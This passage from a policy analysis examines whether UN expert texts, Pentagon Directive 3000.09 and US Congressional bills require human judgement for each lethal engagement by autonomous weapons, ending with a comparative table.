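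Earlier wording was less clear about automated timing. The provisional text of November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" targets. If an officer chooses an aircraft and a missile later recognises and attacks it, the missile has identified and engaged the target without selecting it, so the 2024 wording might have covered the missile. The final wording covers only systems that perform all three functions.

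Paragraph 25 also has a sub-paragraph under which a system still counts as autonomous if people only describe a set of possible targets and their characteristics, but not if they have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets". Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record his understanding that this phrase means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is autonomous.

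This is very close to the distinction the Pentagon draws. In the warship example, paragraph 25 covers a system that fires at whatever meets the officer's criteria, but not one that can fire only at the aircraft an officer has named, even if its computer chooses when to fire.

#### Weapons with more than one mode

Many real systems can either operate automatically or require a person to choose each target. Suppose a ship's combat system has an automatic mode but is currently set to require an officer to name each target. The officer names A and B, and the computer times the shots. Is the system a lethal autonomous weapon in this setting?

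The chair's statement suggests that an automatic mode brings the whole system under paragraph 25, even when nobody is using that mode. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. One could answer that the exclusion for human-chosen targets covers the system when a human chooses the targets, but the chair also said that a system with the capability is included whenever someone uses it. His reading matches the opening words better, though it is difficult to reconcile with the exclusion.

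For now the answer changes little, because the elements aren't binding and an officer who has named both aircraft has already supplied the human judgement they call for. It would matter more under a stricter treaty. If the treaty required, say, a time limit on every autonomous weapon, a navy would need to know whether the limit applied to a ship whose automatic mode was switched off. Drafters could avoid the problem by regulating modes of use instead of whole systems.

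#### Approvals that go out of date

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August, Ireland's delegate says that excluding systems from the rules when a human chooses the target creates a loophole. The delegate worries about the delay between choosing a target and attacking it, arguing that the operator's assessment of the target "degrades" the longer and farther the system operates. Ireland therefore wants the rules to cover such systems.

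Brazil proposed an addition that would have tied the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Panama, Nigeria, Ireland and New Zealand supported the idea, and Germany thought it might help. Germany was concerned that excluding systems such as fire-and-forget missiles could make the description too narrow. The understanding the chair recorded on the last day includes no time limit.

If the exclusion has no time limit, the earlier six-hour permission to strike a bridge falls outside paragraph 25, because a person chose the bridge. The drone swarm sent after a tank formation that has since scattered may also fall outside it. Humanitarian law still applies to both, but a treaty based on paragraph 25 would add nothing in the cases where a rule on automated timing is most needed. A better exclusion would cover only approvals that last for seconds or minutes, and require the target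 to be reassessed after that.

#### Where to put the word "specific"

Delegates also argued over whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred the second wording, which Bangladesh said would make clear that a human had determined every member of the group. The chair thought that wording would turn the members into individual targets and make the word "group" superfluous.

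The difference in wording matters when a target arrives late. Suppose an officer approves fire against a raid of 40 drones, and a 41st joins a minute later. If the officer approved a specific group, the crew could argue that the new drone belongs to it. If the officer approved a group of specific targets, the new drone clearly isn't included, and someone has to approve it separately. That extra approval would be a small burden against slow drones but could take too long against missiles. The chair's wording was adopted, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever defines the group.

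#### Loss of life, and networks of sensors

The reference to loss of life came from delegations that wanted the word "lethal" to have some effect. It probably doesn't exclude missile defences from the description. Phalanx mostly faces missiles with nobody aboard, but it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, and the description depends on what a weapon can do. The December draft had likewise said that a weapon isn't excluded just because it is used only against objects, and the chair confirmed that the two passages form a package.

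Sari sees a different problem in the words "operating together", which replaced the requirement that components be "functionally integrated". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a separate system may fire, and the combination may change from one engagement to the next. According to EJIL: Talk!, it may then be impossible to say in advance what makes up the weapon system. The chair told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari reasonably doubts this, because engineers integrate a launcher with its missile on purpose, whereas a distant radar might send data to the same missile only once. The difference would matter for a network as large as Golden Dome, where almost any sensor could contribute to a shot.

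### Two more years of talks

The final report left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were voting members of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a total of 98 by the middle of the conference.

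The seven countries leading the push for binding rules wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule on 23 October, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft treaty at the end.

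On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Such resolutions aren't binding and can't give the CCW a negotiating mandate. The General Assembly's resolution the previous year had asked CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A vote of this size is good evidence that most governments want international action, but not that they agree on requiring a human decision at each engagement, because they weren't voting on that.

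The governments that opposed a treaty mandate had set out their positions in September. Russia said no one had made a convincing case for new prohibitions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meeting time, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. India also preferred further deliberation. Turkey said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

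France would have accepted negotiations but offered to work towards any mandate that everyone could support. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. Austria said another round of discussion wouldn't resolve anything. Panama suggested that five days of meetings would be enough if governments only wanted to repeat the old debate.

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Jurist attributes the failure to American opposition as well. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, confirms that diplomats couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They extended the talks by two years and told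 states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument whose legal form is undecided.

This goes slightly further than the old mandate, under which the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument. But the result could be a political declaration, and any government can still block it. Since the experts' report doesn't require judgement at each engagement, a new instrument based on it is unlikely to require it either unless Russia, the United States and others change their positions.

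Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would need only the agreement of the states that took part, and could write stricter rules. South Africa, South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums. The United States and Russia stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one, so its stricter rules might not apply to two of the countries with the most advanced weapons.

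### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has more immediate effect than the UN elements because American officials have to follow it. Its main rule requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't require a person to make a new judgement each time a weapon fires.

According to the Congressional Research Service's primer on the policy, human judgement means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. An officer who switches on a ship's automatic defences can make all those decisions before any missile appears. In some settings, the appropriate level of human judgement could still require a decision at every engagement, but the Directive leaves that to the people who design, approve and use the weapon.

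#### Senior review

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

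At the first stage, the officials check whether the design allows appropriate judgement, whether the weapon can stay within the intended time and area, and whether the testing plans are adequate. At the second stage, they look for evidence that the weapon works, that operators can understand its controls, and that training and procedures are ready. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal reviews.

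Like the legal reviewers, these officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, not individual attacks, and they may do so several years before anyone fires it.

#### Supervised defences and crewed aircraft

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if its designers did not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. This exempts most weapons that automate only the timing of fire. The exemption depends on the modes that designers intended, whereas the criterion in paragraph 25 of the UN report depends on what the system can do.

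The Directive also exempts some supervised weapons that choose their own targets. To qualify, a weapon must be used against "materiel targets" in local defence, to counter attacks that are time-critical or too numerous for people to handle. It may protect a crewed base from a fixed position, protect a crewed ship or vehicle from on board, or defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Phalanx on a warship fits this description.

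A crewed aircraft appears to count as a materiel target. Materiel normally means military equipment, and older editions of the Pentagon's dictionary list aircraft, ships and tanks as examples. The 2012 version of the Directive instead made an exception for "selecting humans as targets". A gun that selects an attacking jet is selecting the machine and not the pilot, so both wordings appear to allow crewed aircraft as targets. A supervised weapon can therefore be exempt from senior review even though its normal use may kill a crew whom nobody individually chose to attack.

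The other conditions limit the exemption more than the word "materiel" does. In the warship example, A and B might qualify as targets if they were closing fast to attack the ship. A patrol aircraft circling 200 km away would be hard to describe as making a time-critical attack, and an airliner passing overhead would not qualify because it is not attacking.

Golden Dome would also fit the exemption poorly. An interceptor in orbit defending a whole country doesn't look like a local defence, and it is neither fixed at a base nor on board the thing it protects. If it could select its own targets, the 2023 text would seem to require senior review or a waiver. The exemption covers only senior review, so the rules on testing, legal review and human judgement still apply to exempt weapons.

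#### The revision ordered in 2026

As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published the revision the White House ordered. Sari's 2026 paper on target selection still cites the January 2023 text. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the Directive, though it could notify them without publishing the new version straight away.

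Human Rights Watch reported that a January memo had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement from the Pentagon's AI policy, so it is also uncertain how firmly the 2023 text still governs practice. A revision could settle this in one sentence, but three other details would show how far the policy had moved: whether "specific target group" still excludes a type of aircraft or tank, whether the exemption for supervised defences still covers only local defence, and whether anyone below the deputy secretary can waive senior review.

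### Bills in Congress

Congress could put a rule into law, which would be harder for an administration to change than a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would expand testing of autonomous weapons but prohibit AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. This prohibition would be stronger than the statement of policy in the defence act for 2025, which says AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

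Even so, it would not change the rules for conventional weapons. It might also allow automated timing in a nuclear attack. Once a president had ordered a launch, a computer could still space out the missiles so that they didn't interfere with each other, because the computer wouldn't be making the decision to launch. The full Senate, the House and the president have to agree before it becomes law.

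Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further by barring the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. It would also restrict the use of AI in nuclear launches and domestic surveillance. Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly have pursued rival proposals. None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The effect of a bill like Slotkin's would depend on what a person has to authorise. If a person must authorise each target, the bill would forbid automated target selection but still let a computer time the shots. It would also need an exception for defence against missile raids. If authorising a mission is enough, an officer could comply by switching on an automatic mode, and the bill would add little to the Directive. Senators could avoid years of argument by settling these questions in the bill instead of leaving them to the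 Pentagon's lawyers.

### The answers, text by text

| Text | Status | Must a person judge every lethal engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binding on its parties | No. People must judge each attack, which may include several engagements |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Superseded | No. It recommended limiting how many engagements a system undertakes autonomously |
| UN experts' report, September 2026 | Not binding | No. Control and judgement may be indirect |
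| CCW mandate, November 2026 | Sets up two more years of talks | It doesn't address the question |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | Proposal | No, but autonomous weapons could not target people |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, under revision | No. The weapon must allow "appropriate" judgement |
| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | Draft | No. A person would have to decide on nuclear launches |
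| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Bill | Possibly, if each target needs its own authorisation |
| Asaro's proposed treaty principle | Proposal from 2012 | Yes, whenever the use of force would take a human life |
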